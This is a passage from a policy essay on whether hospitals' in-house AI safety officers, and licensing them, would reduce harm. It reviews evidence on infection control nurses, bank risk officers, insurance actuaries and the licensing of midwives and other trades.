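Not all of Edelman's readers accept that such structures are useless. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on the book, argues that management's versions of a law are "not always detrimental." *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), another essay, considers when symbolic structures might be effective. An equal-opportunity office created for show may still hire someone who takes the job seriously, and the same could happen with an AI officer. Banks' experience with chief risk officers gives some idea of how often this happens.

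A legislature could also make pretence harder by having inspectors check results. An inspector could send the hospital's agent 50 test messages disguised as coming from people with urgent symptoms and count how many reached a nurse in time. If the hospital's legal position depended on that count, a signature would matter much less. But this works only for harms that someone can test for, and if the inspector sends the same 50 messages every year, the count will soon measure how well hospitals prepare for those messages.

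### An officer to blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for the failure of a complicated automated system often falls on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over it. This protects the system's reputation and the people who designed and managed it, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The clogged pipe that started the accident had caused problems for weeks, and managers had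 chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it.

She also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

A hospital's AI officer could end up in the same position. Suppose hospital managers cut the officer's testing time to save money, the vendor then changes the inbox agent without telling anyone, and a patient dies. The hospital can dismiss the officer, announce that it has dealt with the problem and keep using the agent. If the officer is licensed, the state can also revoke the licence, which would make it look even more as though justice had been done.

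Sharma's rule, which makes whoever gives final approval responsible for the whole product, would be especially harsh here because a hospital's officer would be responsible for training data that the vendor had never let them see. An engineer at the company that built the model might at least be able to look at that data.

The operators Elish describes had responsibility without much control, so one remedy is to give the officer more control, including the power to refuse an update, see the vendor's test results and get staff to run more tests. The law should also limit the officer's responsibility to their own decisions and leave the hospital and the vendor liable for theirs. If managers overrule the officer or refuse a request for more testing time, a written record would help show who decided what.

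Professional status might even protect the officer. Choi explains that jurors find it easy to blame doctors who lose patients and lawyers who lose cases, even though some losses are inevitable. The malpractice rule guards against this, so an officer who had tested the agent as thoroughly as other good officers do would have a defence. But that defence depends on officers having agreed what counts as thorough testing, and they haven't yet.

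Fear of blame could also make officers too cautious. If officers risk their careers by approving a useful agent but risk nothing by refusing it, patients may wait longer for answers the agent could have given safely.

### What remains without the licence

The failure of the software licence is not an argument against an in-house safety officer. Hadley expected little from licensing developers but thought a chief AI ethics officer could help keep an organization accountable.

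The lack of settled knowledge is mainly an argument against the licensing exam. A nurse without a safety license doesn't know the right number of test messages either, but if she finds that 20 is too few, she can use 200 the next morning. A state board might need three years to change the answer on its exam. Auditors lack the same knowledge, and licensing them would require somebody to supply it.

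The cost of employing a safety officer is an argument against any law that requires every deployer to have one, whether or not the officer must be licensed. Licensing raises that cost by making officers scarcer and perhaps by requiring insurance. Most small organizations could afford either version if the law applied only above a certain level of risk and allowed them to share officers, though a shared officer is not really in-house.

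The objections that a safety officer may be there for show, or to take the blame, apply to any in-house officer, licensed or not. A hospital can ignore an unlicensed officer's work just as easily, and dismiss the officer just as publicly when something goes wrong. Dropping the licence would make the officer's signature less persuasive and remove one form of punishment. It might also remove the officer's best defence in court, if the profession ever agreed on what good work looks like.

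## Do in-house safety roles reduce harm?

Researchers have studied hospitals, banks and insurance companies to see whether in-house safety roles reduce harm or are only for show. Hospital infection control has the best record, and chief risk officers at banks have a mixed one. Insurers with in-house actuaries are more likely to set aside too little money than insurers that use outside ones. The Gujarat experiment assigned pollution auditors at random, but none of the main studies did this with safety staff, so other differences between the organizations could explain some of the results.

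### Infection control nurses

According to *A review of health system infection control measures in developing countries*, a staphylococcus epidemic in American hospitals in the 1950s and 1960s led to several attempts to find out whether tracking infections helped to prevent them. Hospitals were then setting up infection control programs, usually run by nurses whose job was much like the AI officer's. The nurses worked for the hospital, looked for harm caused by its own care, and had to persuade surgeons to change their habits.

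In the early 1970s the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, began a study called SENIC to see whether hospital infection control programs worked. The researchers chose 338 hospitals at random, surveyed hospitals about what their programs did, and had reviewers read the records of about 339,000 patients admitted in 1970 or in 1975–76. *The efficacy of infection surveillance and control programs in preventing nosocomial infections* (Haley, Culver and colleagues, 1985) reported that intensive programs were associated with lower rates of urinary infections, surgical wound infections, pneumonia and blood infections.

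Infections fell by about 32% where a program had four components, which the CDC's *Public Health Focus* lists:

- organized tracking of infections, together with vigorous efforts to control them
- at least one full-time infection control practitioner for every 250 beds
- a trained hospital epidemiologist, meaning a physician who knows how infections spread
- for surgical wounds, reports to surgeons on how often wounds became infected.

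Haley and colleagues also found that infections rose by 18% between 1970 and 1976 in hospitals without effective programs. A researcher who looked only at the best hospitals, before and after their programs began, would therefore probably have underestimated what those programs achieved.

The main weakness is that hospitals chose their own programs. A hospital that paid for an extra nurse and a trained physician in 1973 may also have had cleaner operating rooms. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured among hospitals and patients, but couldn't adjust for any they hadn't measured.

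The 32% figure is a projection of what a complete program would do. Only 0.2% of American hospitals had programs that worked against all four kinds of infection, which would be about one hospital in a sample of 338, so the figure probably combines separate estimates for each kind.

SENIC is still the strongest evidence that an in-house safety role can prevent harm. It used a random sample, followed changes over time and counted infections the same way everywhere. Different infections also responded to different program components. The components shouldn't have mattered so much if well-run hospitals just had fewer infections of every kind, so good programs probably caused much of the improvement. SENIC is weaker evidence for any single component, and it doesn't prove that hiring one nurse per 250 beds is enough.

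#### What hospitals did with the result

The Joint Commission made infection control programs part of its accreditation standards in 1976. In the mid-1970s, hospitals were preventing about 6% of the infections their patients would otherwise have caught. By 1983 they had become much more active at infection control, but the figure had risen to only 9%, according to *Update from the SENIC project. Hospital infection control* (1985). The share of hospitals that told surgeons their own infection rates had fallen from 19% to 13%.

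Hospitals had a financial reason to do better. According to the CDC, an infection-control program covering 250 beds cost an estimated $60,000 a year in 1985 dollars. The program paid for itself if it prevented about 6% of infections, because Medicare had begun paying hospitals fixed amounts and hospitals usually bore the cost of treating infections. Most hospitals still left out at least one of the components that worked. Hospitals required to have an AI officer could easily leave out effective safety measures too, especially as a hospital may save nothing when its inbox agent correctly passes on a message about chest pain.

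Later studies have looked at a cheaper arrangement, the link nurse, who works on an ordinary ward, takes on infection control as an extra duty, and keeps in touch with the hospital's specialists. *Infection control link nurses in acute care hospitals* reviews this research, including a study by Miyachi at a Japanese university hospital with 1,133 beds. After the hospital introduced link nurses, its monthly rate of MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, fell from 6.3% to 5.0%. Staff also used 17.3% more hand soap, which suggests one way the nurses might have helped.

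But the study had no comparison hospital. Hospitals tend to start such a scheme after a bad period, and the infection rate may then fall on its own. Another study in the review audited 20 wards and found that those with link nurses complied better with infection control standards, though compliance is only a step toward fewer infections. In a private hospital in China, hand hygiene improved from 50% to 83% during a campaign that involved link nurses, but this study had no comparison group either.

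These studies provide little evidence about causation, but they make it plausible that a clinic could benefit somewhat from a part-time AI deputy, such as a nurse who checks the agent's messages alongside her usual work, if someone with more training supports her.

### Chief risk officers

Infection control nurses and surgeons both want to prevent infections. Safety staff at banks have a harder job, because banks make money by taking risks. A chief risk officer monitors a bank's exposure to losses across all its businesses and may have to restrain traders whose bonuses depend on taking more risk.

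Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks. They gave each one a yearly score for the strength of its risk management from 1994 to 2009. The score combined six facts:

- whether the company had a chief risk officer
- whether the officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
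- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average.

They then looked at each company's share losses on the worst 5% of trading days in the following year, which averaged 4.7%. A company that scored one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation, had losses 5.4% to 13.2% smaller, depending on the statistical model. That would reduce the average loss on those days from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%, a modest but useful improvement.

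Companies with higher scores before the financial crisis also had a smaller share of bad loans in 2007 and 2008. They seemed to own fewer of the risky mortgage securities that set off the crisis, but that difference disappeared when Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the biggest banks' very large holdings.

By 2008 every company in the sample had a chief risk officer under the study's broad definition, so having one can't explain why some companies got through the crisis better than others. Over the whole period, the officer was among the five best-paid executives only about a fifth of the time.

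Cautious banks may both take fewer risks and promote their risk officers, in which case the officers deserve less of the credit for the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of this in how banks responded to the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The banks that suffered most had good reason to strengthen their risk management, but they did so no more than other banks. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change and affects whom it hires.

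Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with part of the problem by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture. Stronger risk management was still associated with smaller losses. But a new board might promote the risk officer and sell risky assets in the same year, and the effects of both changes would then be attributed to the officer. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further statistical tests that such changes couldn't explain the whole result, but they acknowledged that the two explanations are very hard to separate. Their study is good evidence that banks with strong risk officers tend to have lower risk, but weaker evidence that the officers cause it.

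#### The officers who went with more risk

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied banks' use of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or a currency. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, they examined the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest derivatives, including credit derivatives, but no more likely to use older and safer kinds, such as futures.

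JPMorgan promoted a chief risk officer in 2002, and its credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold by 2008. The whole market was booming, so that growth alone is weak evidence. The difference between banks' purchases of risky and traditional derivatives is stronger evidence, because banks that were simply growing would probably have bought more of both.

The researchers suggest two explanations. The first is that risk managers were trying to help banks earn more for each unit of risk. They had lost influence during the prosperous 1990s and won it back by promising to do this. When banks promoted them to satisfy regulators after a series of scandals, they kept that goal and saw complex derivatives as a way to achieve it. The second is moral licensing, in which people behave less carefully because they feel that they, or their organization, have already done the responsible thing. Other managers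 could relax because risk now seemed to be the chief risk officer's job.

Another, more innocent explanation is that banks planning to trade complex derivatives wanted someone to manage them. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives businesses had stronger risk management. The timing of an appointment can't rule this out, since a bank may hire the officer first and expand afterwards. This study's evidence of causation is therefore about as strong as Ellul and Yerramilli's.

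Both findings can be true, because a bank could own more derivatives and still lose less on its worst days if it managed them well. The studies also used different measures. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin looked at whether a bank had appointed an officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli rated banks higher if their officers were senior and well paid.

This doesn't fully resolve the conflict. The officers whom Pernell and her colleagues blame had recently been made executives, and a bank scores higher in the other study if its risk officer is an executive. If more power always led risk officers to make banks safer, those promotions should have helped. What the officer wants presumably matters too. Mikes, who studied banks' risk departments, found that some were enthusiastic about measuring risk, while others distrusted the numbers and asked executives to think about how things might go wrong. Giving more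 power to the first kind of department might just produce better arguments for making a trade.

Many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but got into much less trouble with derivatives, which is hard to explain if the post itself was to blame. Pernell wonders whether Canadian officers had different goals or whether their chief executives and investors controlled them better.

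An AI officer could have the same problems. American federal agencies expect their chief AI officers to promote AI as well as control it, much as banks expected risk officers to increase returns. Moral licensing could also affect hospital staff. A nurse who used to read every AI draft carefully may start to skim once the hospital announces that an officer is responsible for AI safety.

### When the law makes a bank appoint an officer

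Most of the banks in those studies appointed risk officers voluntarily. A law requiring AI officers would force the post on organizations that hadn't wanted one. The United States has already tried something similar in its banking law.

After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the rules that followed it required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also had to have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make changes with those that already complied. Both groups were subject to the rest of the new law, so a difference between them should show the effect of the committee or the officer.

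After 2010, risk, measured by day-to-day movements in share price, fell both at banks that newly appointed a committee or an officer and at banks that already had one. It fell slightly more at the banks that already had one. A study of only the banks that made new appointments would have credited the appointments with an improvement that happened in both groups.

The banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer became riskier relative to the 19 banks that already had one, by an amount equal to 23% of a typical bank's risk. But only four banks had to appoint an officer, and the 19 had been hit harder by the crisis, so their risk had further to fall. When the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

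The evidence on committees is more reliable. The researchers studied fourteen banks that had to add one, and also compared banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold. Neither comparison showed that committees reduced the main measure of risk. Too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold to make the second comparison for chief risk officers.

The researchers later extended the data to 2018 and tested 120 combinations of risk measures and methods (*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). Risk was significantly lower in 3% of the combinations, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in the other 83%. The researchers conclude that the requirements had no effect on risk. However, the 120 results are not independent, because they reuse the same small group of banks.

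The 2019 study counted a bank as having a chief risk officer only if an executive's title contained the word "risk." It excluded chief credit officers who did much the same work, although Ellul and Yerramilli would have counted a chief credit officer who was responsible for risk across the whole company. For some of the four banks, the law may therefore have changed little except a job title. The researchers also couldn't tell from public documents whether a new officer had the required experience or reported to the right people.

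This design is the most relevant for judging a legal requirement, but four banks are too few to show that forced appointments don't work. There is also no good evidence from banking that such appointments work. The committee result is more worrying for supporters of a mandate, because 14 banks complied with no obvious improvement.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues also mention two studies of financial companies that chose their own risk-management arrangements. Hines and Peters found that voluntary risk committees had a largely symbolic effect. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns during the crisis, while having a risk committee made no difference. The second study fits the idea that a reporting line matters more than a title, though shareholders' returns aren't the same as safety.

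### Actuaries inside and outside the insurer

American property insurers must all have an actuary certify their reserves, so researchers can't compare insurers with and without one. But they can compare different kinds of actuary unusually well, because they can see later whether a reserve was large enough.

*In-House Provision of Corporate Services* (Weiss, Cheng and Lin, 2024) explains the method using Nationwide Mutual. In 2006 the company estimated the total cost of its claims at $35.86 billion. Five years later, with most of the claims settled, it estimated the cost of the same claims at $35.69 billion, so it had originally set aside about $170 million too much.

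Weiss and colleagues compared the reserves American insurers set aside with what they turned out to need, using 7,455 yearly reports from between 1999 and 2010. In-house actuaries certified 28% of the reports. Insurers with in-house actuaries set aside less, relative to what they needed, than insurers with outside actuaries. The difference was larger at financially weak insurers, which have the most to gain from hiding a shortfall. On average, weak insurers' reserves were too low by about 7% of their assets.

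The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened financial reporting by publicly traded companies. Afterwards, financially weak public insurers with outside actuaries became more cautious about their reserves, while those with in-house actuaries didn't. The in-house actuaries did worse even though accounting rules called for an outside review when an employee certified the reserves.

Weiss and colleagues matched 1,411 reports by in-house actuaries with reports from similar insurers that used outside ones. The matching could account for size or type of business, but not for managers' intentions, and managers who want low reserves may choose an employee because an employee is easier to influence. The result supports the worry about pressure on employees, but it doesn't prove that moving the same actuary outside the company would fix the problem.

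Canada may be different. According to Weiss and colleagues, *Loss Reserves and the Employment Status of the Appointed Actuary* (Kelly, Kleffner and Li, 2012) found no significant link between Canadian insurers' use of an in-house actuary and the size of their reserve errors. The study measured the size of errors regardless of their direction, so this result doesn't establish that the Canadian actuary's stronger legal position makes a difference. If in-house actuaries were usually $10 million too low and outside ones $10 million too high, that measure would show no difference between them.

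Holding a senior position seems to make it harder for in-house professionals to stay independent. *Actuarial Independence and Managerial Discretion* (Kamiya and Milidonis, 2018) covers only American insurers with in-house actuaries, from 2007 to 2014. Actuaries who were also company officers set reserves differently from those who weren't, in ways consistent with the company's interest in reducing taxes and managing its reported profits. The officers had more authority than their colleagues, but they also had an executive's reasons to want particular results.

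Outside actuaries also vary in their effect. Gaver and Paterson (2001), in *The Association between External Monitoring and Earnings Management*, studied the reserves that 465 insurers set in 1993. Weak insurers normally reserved too little, but this tendency almost vanished when both the auditor and the actuary came from the six largest accounting firms. Actuaries from other firms had less effect. Gaver and Paterson suspect that actuaries at the big firms were more aware that someone might sue the auditor. They couldn't test this directly, and insurers willing to hire two demanding firms may have been more honest to begin with.

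Government inspections may also help. Syracuse University's *The Effect of External Monitoring on Conservative Financial Reporting* (2022) describes research by Reddic, Bisco and Booker, who found that insurers reported more cautious reserves after state examinations. However, *Reserve Management and Audit Committee Characteristics* cites earlier studies to argue that auditors and regulators are generally ineffective at preventing insurers from manipulating reserves. Together, the reserve studies give a hospital some reason to have an outsider check its AI officer's work and to choose that outsider carefully.

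### Radiation officers, clinical engineers and workplace safety staff

The studies of nurses, risk officers and actuaries don't show whether radiation safety officers prevent overdoses or clinical engineers prevent equipment failures. Testing those effects would require separate comparisons, which are harder to make than they seem.

Because the law requires American hospitals to have a radiation safety officer, researchers have no ordinary group of hospitals without one to use for comparison. They could compare hospitals before and after the requirement began, but dose limits, inspections and training rules also affect how much radiation people receive, so the officer would be only one possible reason for any fall in accidents. Comparing hospitals that have full-time officers with those that have part-time ones would be more useful, if researchers adjusted for how much radioactive material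 each hospital used. Enforcement records wouldn't be enough, because a missing officer is a violation whether or not anyone gets hurt.

Japanese hospitals would be a better place to study clinical engineers, because the number of engineers can vary between hospitals. But comparing those hospitals would be difficult, since a large university hospital is likely to have more engineers, more ventilators and sicker patients than a small local one. The Japanese study of link nurses doesn't show whether clinical engineers reduce harm, because link nurses deal with infections rather than equipment.

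Comparing injury rates can mislead us about whether workplace safety professionals reduce harm. A steel mill needs more of them than an insurance office does, and it will have more injuries however good they are, so a simple comparison would make safety staff appear to cause injuries. Comparing similar factories can instead make safety staff look more effective than they are, because a manager who cares about safety may hire more of them and also buy better machine guards.

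Better reporting can mislead researchers even when they compare two otherwise identical workplaces. Suppose the AI agent at one hospital mishandles 50 messages a year, and the hospital's safety officer finds 40 of them. At a second hospital, which has no officer, the agent mishandles 100 and staff notice five. The first hospital's records will show eight times as many errors, although its patients are safer. A regulator that ranked hospitals by reported errors would penalize the one with the officer.

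SENIC avoided most of this by having its own reviewers look for infections in every hospital's records. But a hospital with an infection control program might keep fuller records, so reviewers might find more of its infections. The researchers ran a separate study at one hospital, *Effect of an infection surveillance and control program*, in which they tracked infections directly as part of testing whether a program affected the accuracy of later record reviews.

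A similar method would work for AI officers. A chain of 40 hospitals could appoint officers at 20 of them, chosen at random, and wait a year before appointing the rest. Researchers could then test all 40 with the kind of disguised messages an inspector might use. Random selection would keep the most careful hospitals from all going first, and the test messages would mean researchers didn't have to rely on what each hospital chose to report. Forty hospitals might be too few to detect a small improvement, but that is still ten times the number of banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer.

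### What went with better results

Staffing mattered in SENIC, and the ratio was one full-time practitioner per 250 beds. By that standard, an IT manager who tests an AI agent alongside two other roles isn't a serious safety program. AI has no equivalent ratio yet, and bed count would be a poor basis for one because the need for checking depends more on what the agent does. Safety staff also need support from someone with specialist training, as the infection control nurses had from a trained physician. Whether that person should also need a licence is a separate question.

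The evidence that authority helps safety staff reduce harm comes mainly from banks. Keys and colleagues, cited by Ellul and Yerramilli, found fewer defaults on the mortgages of lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay. Pay is a rough sign of influence. But the officer-actuaries show why a hospital shouldn't simply make its AI officer a vice president with the same bonus as everyone else. If the bonus depends on how many messages the agent answers without human help, the officer will lose money by switching the agent off.

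Measurement is the easiest of these to copy. Infection control programs told surgeons how often their patients' wounds became infected, which made an invisible problem harder to ignore. An AI officer could send each clinic a monthly count of the faulty drafts its staff had approved. The officer could also use the insurers' method of checking an estimate years later. Every few months, the hospital could take the messages the agent had marked as routine and see which of those patients had since gone to the emergency room.

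## Does a licence improve the work?

The studies of nurses, risk officers and actuaries compared different ways of arranging an in-house role, so they provide little evidence about licensing the people who fill it. To isolate the effect of a licence, researchers would have to compare licensed officers with unlicensed ones who had the same job, authority and budget. If they instead compared hospitals that had a licensed officer with hospitals that had no officer, they would credit the licence with whatever any competent person in the post would have achieved.

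Economists have studied licensing in many other jobs. They almost always find that stricter licensing raises prices, but only occasionally find that it improves the work. The best evidence of an improvement comes from the licensing of American midwives a century ago.

### Two accounts of licensing

Economists explain licensing in two ways. In the favourable account, customers can't tell good practitioners from bad ones, so bad ones stay in business by charging less. A licence keeps out people who can't pass an exam or finish the training. Customers then pay more, because training costs money and the cheapest practitioners have gone, but the work is better on average.

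In the unfavourable account, a licence mainly protects the people who already have one. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026), a blog post by an economics editor, compares the politics of licensing to old campaigns to limit alcohol. Baptists supported the limits on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because the limits made smuggling more profitable. A licence for AI officers could likewise draw support from people who worry about patients and from companies that sell training courses. If this account is right, prices rise while quality stays the same or falls. Licensed workers with few rivals have less reason to try hard, and customers who can't afford them may hire someone worse or do the job themselves.

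Prices should rise under either account, so we can only tell which one fits a particular job by looking at quality. Prices do seem to rise, by 3% to 13% according to Econlib's *Timmons on Occupational Licensing*. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) used data from 44 countries and found that licensed workers earn 6% to 19% more than comparable unlicensed ones.

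Both accounts can be true of the same job. Most patients would want a licensed surgeon, and many would also like a shorter wait for one. The blog post quotes figures showing that the American population grew by 50% between 1980 and 2025, while first-year places at traditional medical schools grew by only 34%. More than two people applied for every place in 2025.

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, tried to weigh the benefits of licensing against its costs for jobs that some states license and others don't. They estimated that licensing a job reduced the value that workers and customers got from it by about 12%. Customers did value the licensed service more, but only by about $8 for every extra $10 they paid. The estimate is weak evidence about medicine or any other job that every state licenses.

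### Midwives

In the early twentieth century, most American women gave birth at home with a doctor or a midwife, and roughly 700 mothers died for every 100,000 births. The leading cause was puerperal fever, an infection that birth attendants could carry between patients. Doctors blamed midwives for it, although studies at the time found that mothers attended by doctors were more likely to die than those attended by trained midwives.

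Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, studied what happened as 22 states began to require licences for midwives between 1900 and 1940. The states did this at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had just passed a law with those that hadn't. Maternal deaths fell by 7% to 8% where a state required a licence. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War, so if the laws helped only midwives' patients, deaths among those women must have fallen by about 18%.

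The laws very probably saved lives. If a general improvement in hygiene had caused the fall in maternal deaths, other infections should have become less deadly at the same time, but deaths from tetanus and from sepsis unrelated to childbirth did not fall with the new laws. Maternal deaths also were not already dropping faster in states that were about to pass a law.

Licence requirements for midwives varied widely. Anderson and colleagues had figures from before and after the law for 18 states. In eight, a midwife could qualify with basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Five required an exam, and five required graduation from a school of midwifery. Deaths fell by about 5% even under the basic-instruction laws, and the exam states did no better. But that comparison is too imprecise to rule out, by the usual statistical standard, that an exam cut deaths by another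 7% or raised them by 8%. Deaths fell more in the states that required graduation, but that difference could also be due to chance.

The midwives' instruction was simple. South Carolina mostly taught them what not to do and how to keep things clean. Mississippi had no exam and judged applicants partly on their reputation for calling a doctor when a birth went wrong. An AI officer with a comparable education would know a few things never to let the agent do, and when to call someone who understood the agent better.

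States could perhaps have saved as many lives by requiring the instruction without the licence. But midwives generally worked for themselves, so states had no employer to hold responsible for training them and used the licence instead. It worked better where officials took it seriously. Deaths fell by about 9% in cities, where by many accounts enforcement was stricter, and by a statistically uncertain 4% in the countryside. A hospital's AI officer has an employer, so a legislature could order the hospital to train the officer and fine it for failing to, without requiring a licence.

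Early midwifery laws restricted who could do the work, but later ones gave women more choice of midwife and had a different effect. Kiser studied births from 1989 to 2021 in states that began to license midwives who weren't nurses. Home births rose by 20% to 30%, with little sign of any change in the health of mothers or babies.

### Plumbers, drivers and the wider record

In *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020), Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues used data from a website where homeowners post a job and plumbers, painters and other tradespeople offer a price. They scored how strict each state's licensing rules were for 18 occupations and compared the results of more than 900,000 requests. Where the rules were stricter by a typical amount, homeowners got 2.2% fewer offers and paid 3.2% more. They were no more likely to give a five-star rating or to use the site again.

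Homeowners also paid little attention to licences. The website took about six days to check a tradesperson's licence before showing a badge. The badge made no measurable difference to the tradesperson's chance of being hired, but a first customer review did. In a separate survey, fewer than 1% of people who had bought home improvements put licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone.

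As the researchers acknowledge, a five-star review is a poor measure of safety. A homeowner can't see the wiring behind the wall, and a roof may leak long after the review. Very rare disasters might not show up in the data, and harm to the neighbours wouldn't either.

Hall, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers*, measured quality more directly, using Uber's records of how its drivers drive. Uber sends drivers who are nearby, so whether a passenger gets a licensed one is largely chance. The researchers compared New York City with New Jersey, and studied Houston after it loosened its rules. They found no consistent evidence that licensed drivers drove more safely or got better ratings. In Houston, new drivers performed no differently from previously licensed ones, despite large differences in age and experience. But all these drivers presumably had an ordinary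 driving licence already, so there were fewer bad drivers left for the occupational licence to exclude.

Reviews of the research are mostly discouraging. *Competition and Regulation in the Professions and Occupations* (2024), written by the OECD's competition staff, says the relationship between regulation and quality is not clear-cut and warns that licensing can raise prices without a matching gain in safety. A 2015 White House report, quoted by the Mackinac Center, found that stricter licensing went with better quality in only 2 of 12 studies. *Prior Research Findings*, from the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing, similarly reports that most studies find either no relationship between licensing and quality or a mixed one.

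These counts weight every study equally, and some of the null results come from weak tests, but others are hard to dismiss. Anderson and colleagues describe research by Kleiner and Kudrle on the teeth of new Air Force recruits, who had grown up under different states' rules for dentists. Recruits from the strictest states had no better teeth, although strict rules seemed to make basic dental work more expensive.

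Engineers would be a more useful comparison for AI officers, because their mistakes can kill strangers. Most states exempt engineers from licensing if they work for a company, so researchers could compare accidents involving licensed and exempt engineers, if they could find enough who did similar work. Among the trades that economists have studied, electricians are probably the closest comparison. Farronato and colleagues cite work by Carroll and Gaston that found stricter licensing either did nothing for the quality of electrical work or made it worse. Stricter licensing could make it worse if people who can't afford an electrician do their own wiring.

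### Certified infection control staff

Infection control offers close to the right comparison, because some hospitals have board-certified staff and others have uncertified staff doing the same job. *Evaluation of Infection Preventionists' Competencies*, a study of government hospitals in Bahrain, cites earlier research linking certified staff with fewer drug-resistant infections.

That is encouraging, but the certificate is voluntary, so keen nurses and well-run hospitals may be more likely to have it. If it mostly identifies people who were already good at the job, requiring everyone else to get it won't make them equally good. Certified staff may also find more infections. *Hospital Context Determinants of Variability in Healthcare-Associated Infection Prevalence* reports that hospitals with more infection control staff per bed recorded more infections, perhaps because they detected more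 or had hired people in response to an outbreak.

A compulsory certificate could also leave hospitals short of staff. *Bridging the Gap* (Holmes, McCarty and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2020 survey in which fewer than half of infection control staff had the certificate or planned to get it. Fewer than three-quarters of those who take the exam pass the first time. SENIC's results depended on having enough infection control staff for the number of beds, so a rule that disqualified half of them might do more harm than good.

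*Demonstrating Measurable Impact Within Infection Prevention and Control Through Certification* (Dangles and Al Mohajer, 2026) describes a newer credential for leaders in the field from the board that runs the exam. Candidates submit a portfolio of their work, which trained assessors judge, instead of sitting an exam. An AI officer could submit a safety case and a year of test results in the same way. But only someone who had already done the job could assemble such a portfolio, so it couldn't be the entry requirement for a new profession.

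### Why licensing worked for midwives

Before the licensing laws, anybody could call herself a midwife, and some midwives evidently needed to learn basic cleanliness, so a little instruction could make a large difference. Farronato and colleagues compared strict licences with lenient ones, and left out places where a trade had no state licence at all. A Rhode Island plumber, for example, needed five years' experience and had to pass two exams, while a painting contractor in Massachusetts only had to pay $250. The study's results therefore don't show what happens when a state first licenses an unregulated job, as it would with AI officers.

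The gap in skill among AI officers may not be as wide as it was among midwives. A large hospital would probably interview several candidates and pick someone sensible. A clinic might give the job to whoever understood the computers, and a short compulsory course could help a lot there. But the IT manager who sends the agent four test messages a month may already know that four is too few. He needs more time, which a licence wouldn't give him.

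Whether a licence helps also depends on how well customers can judge the work. A homeowner can see whether the tap still drips and can read reviews from the plumber's previous customers. In the 2024 version of their study, Farronato and colleagues report some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes, so a licence should be worth more where there are no reviews. Patients can't review a hospital's AI officer, which makes AI safety much more like midwifery in 1900 than plumbing today in this respect. Most patients would never learn the officer's name, and one whose message about chest pain went unanswered might not know that an AI agent had handled it.

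Some questions in midwifery also had the same right answer in every home. Wisconsin's 12-question exam included one on how to tell whether the baby was in a normal position. A few rules for AI agents may be nearly as general, such as testing an update on old messages before using it with patients, and having someone ready to answer when the agent is off. An officer could learn those rules in an afternoon. Because the harder questions are still unsettled, a licensing exam would cover fairly little.

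The evidence on midwives supports compulsory training more strongly than it supports a licensing exam. It also suggests that inspectors should check whether safety officers follow their training.

### When the employer does the choosing

The argument that licensing improves work assumes that buyers want good work but can't recognize it. A homeowner hiring a plumber wants good work because a bad job leaves their own floor wet. A hospital might easily recognize a good AI safety officer and still prefer a more obliging one, because a weak officer may let it launch its agent sooner, and the harm falls on the patient if the agent misses a heart attack.

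A licence would stop the hospital from appointing someone incompetent, but the hospital could still interview ten licensed officers and choose the one least likely to object to anything. The OECD lists harm to third parties, separately from customers' ignorance, as a reason to regulate professions. Whether a licence reduces that harm depends on what the licensed person does when the employer pushes back.

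Teachers are a closer parallel than plumbers, because schools hire them and pupils are the ones affected. The evidence on whether licensing improves teaching is mixed. The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists a New York City study by Kane, Rockoff and Staiger as finding that certification had no effect on pupils' test scores. Farronato and colleagues cite research by Larsen in which stricter licensing was associated with better teaching, mostly in richer areas. If AI licensing followed that pattern, it would help most at hospitals that could already attract good officers.

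Nursing homes are an even closer comparison. American law requires the larger ones to employ a qualified social worker, and Bowblis and Smith compared homes on either side of the size threshold. Homes above it employed more qualified social workers, but mainly in place of unqualified staff, and they found no improvement in care. A hospital required to hire a licensed AI officer could similarly replace the nurse who had been testing the agent.

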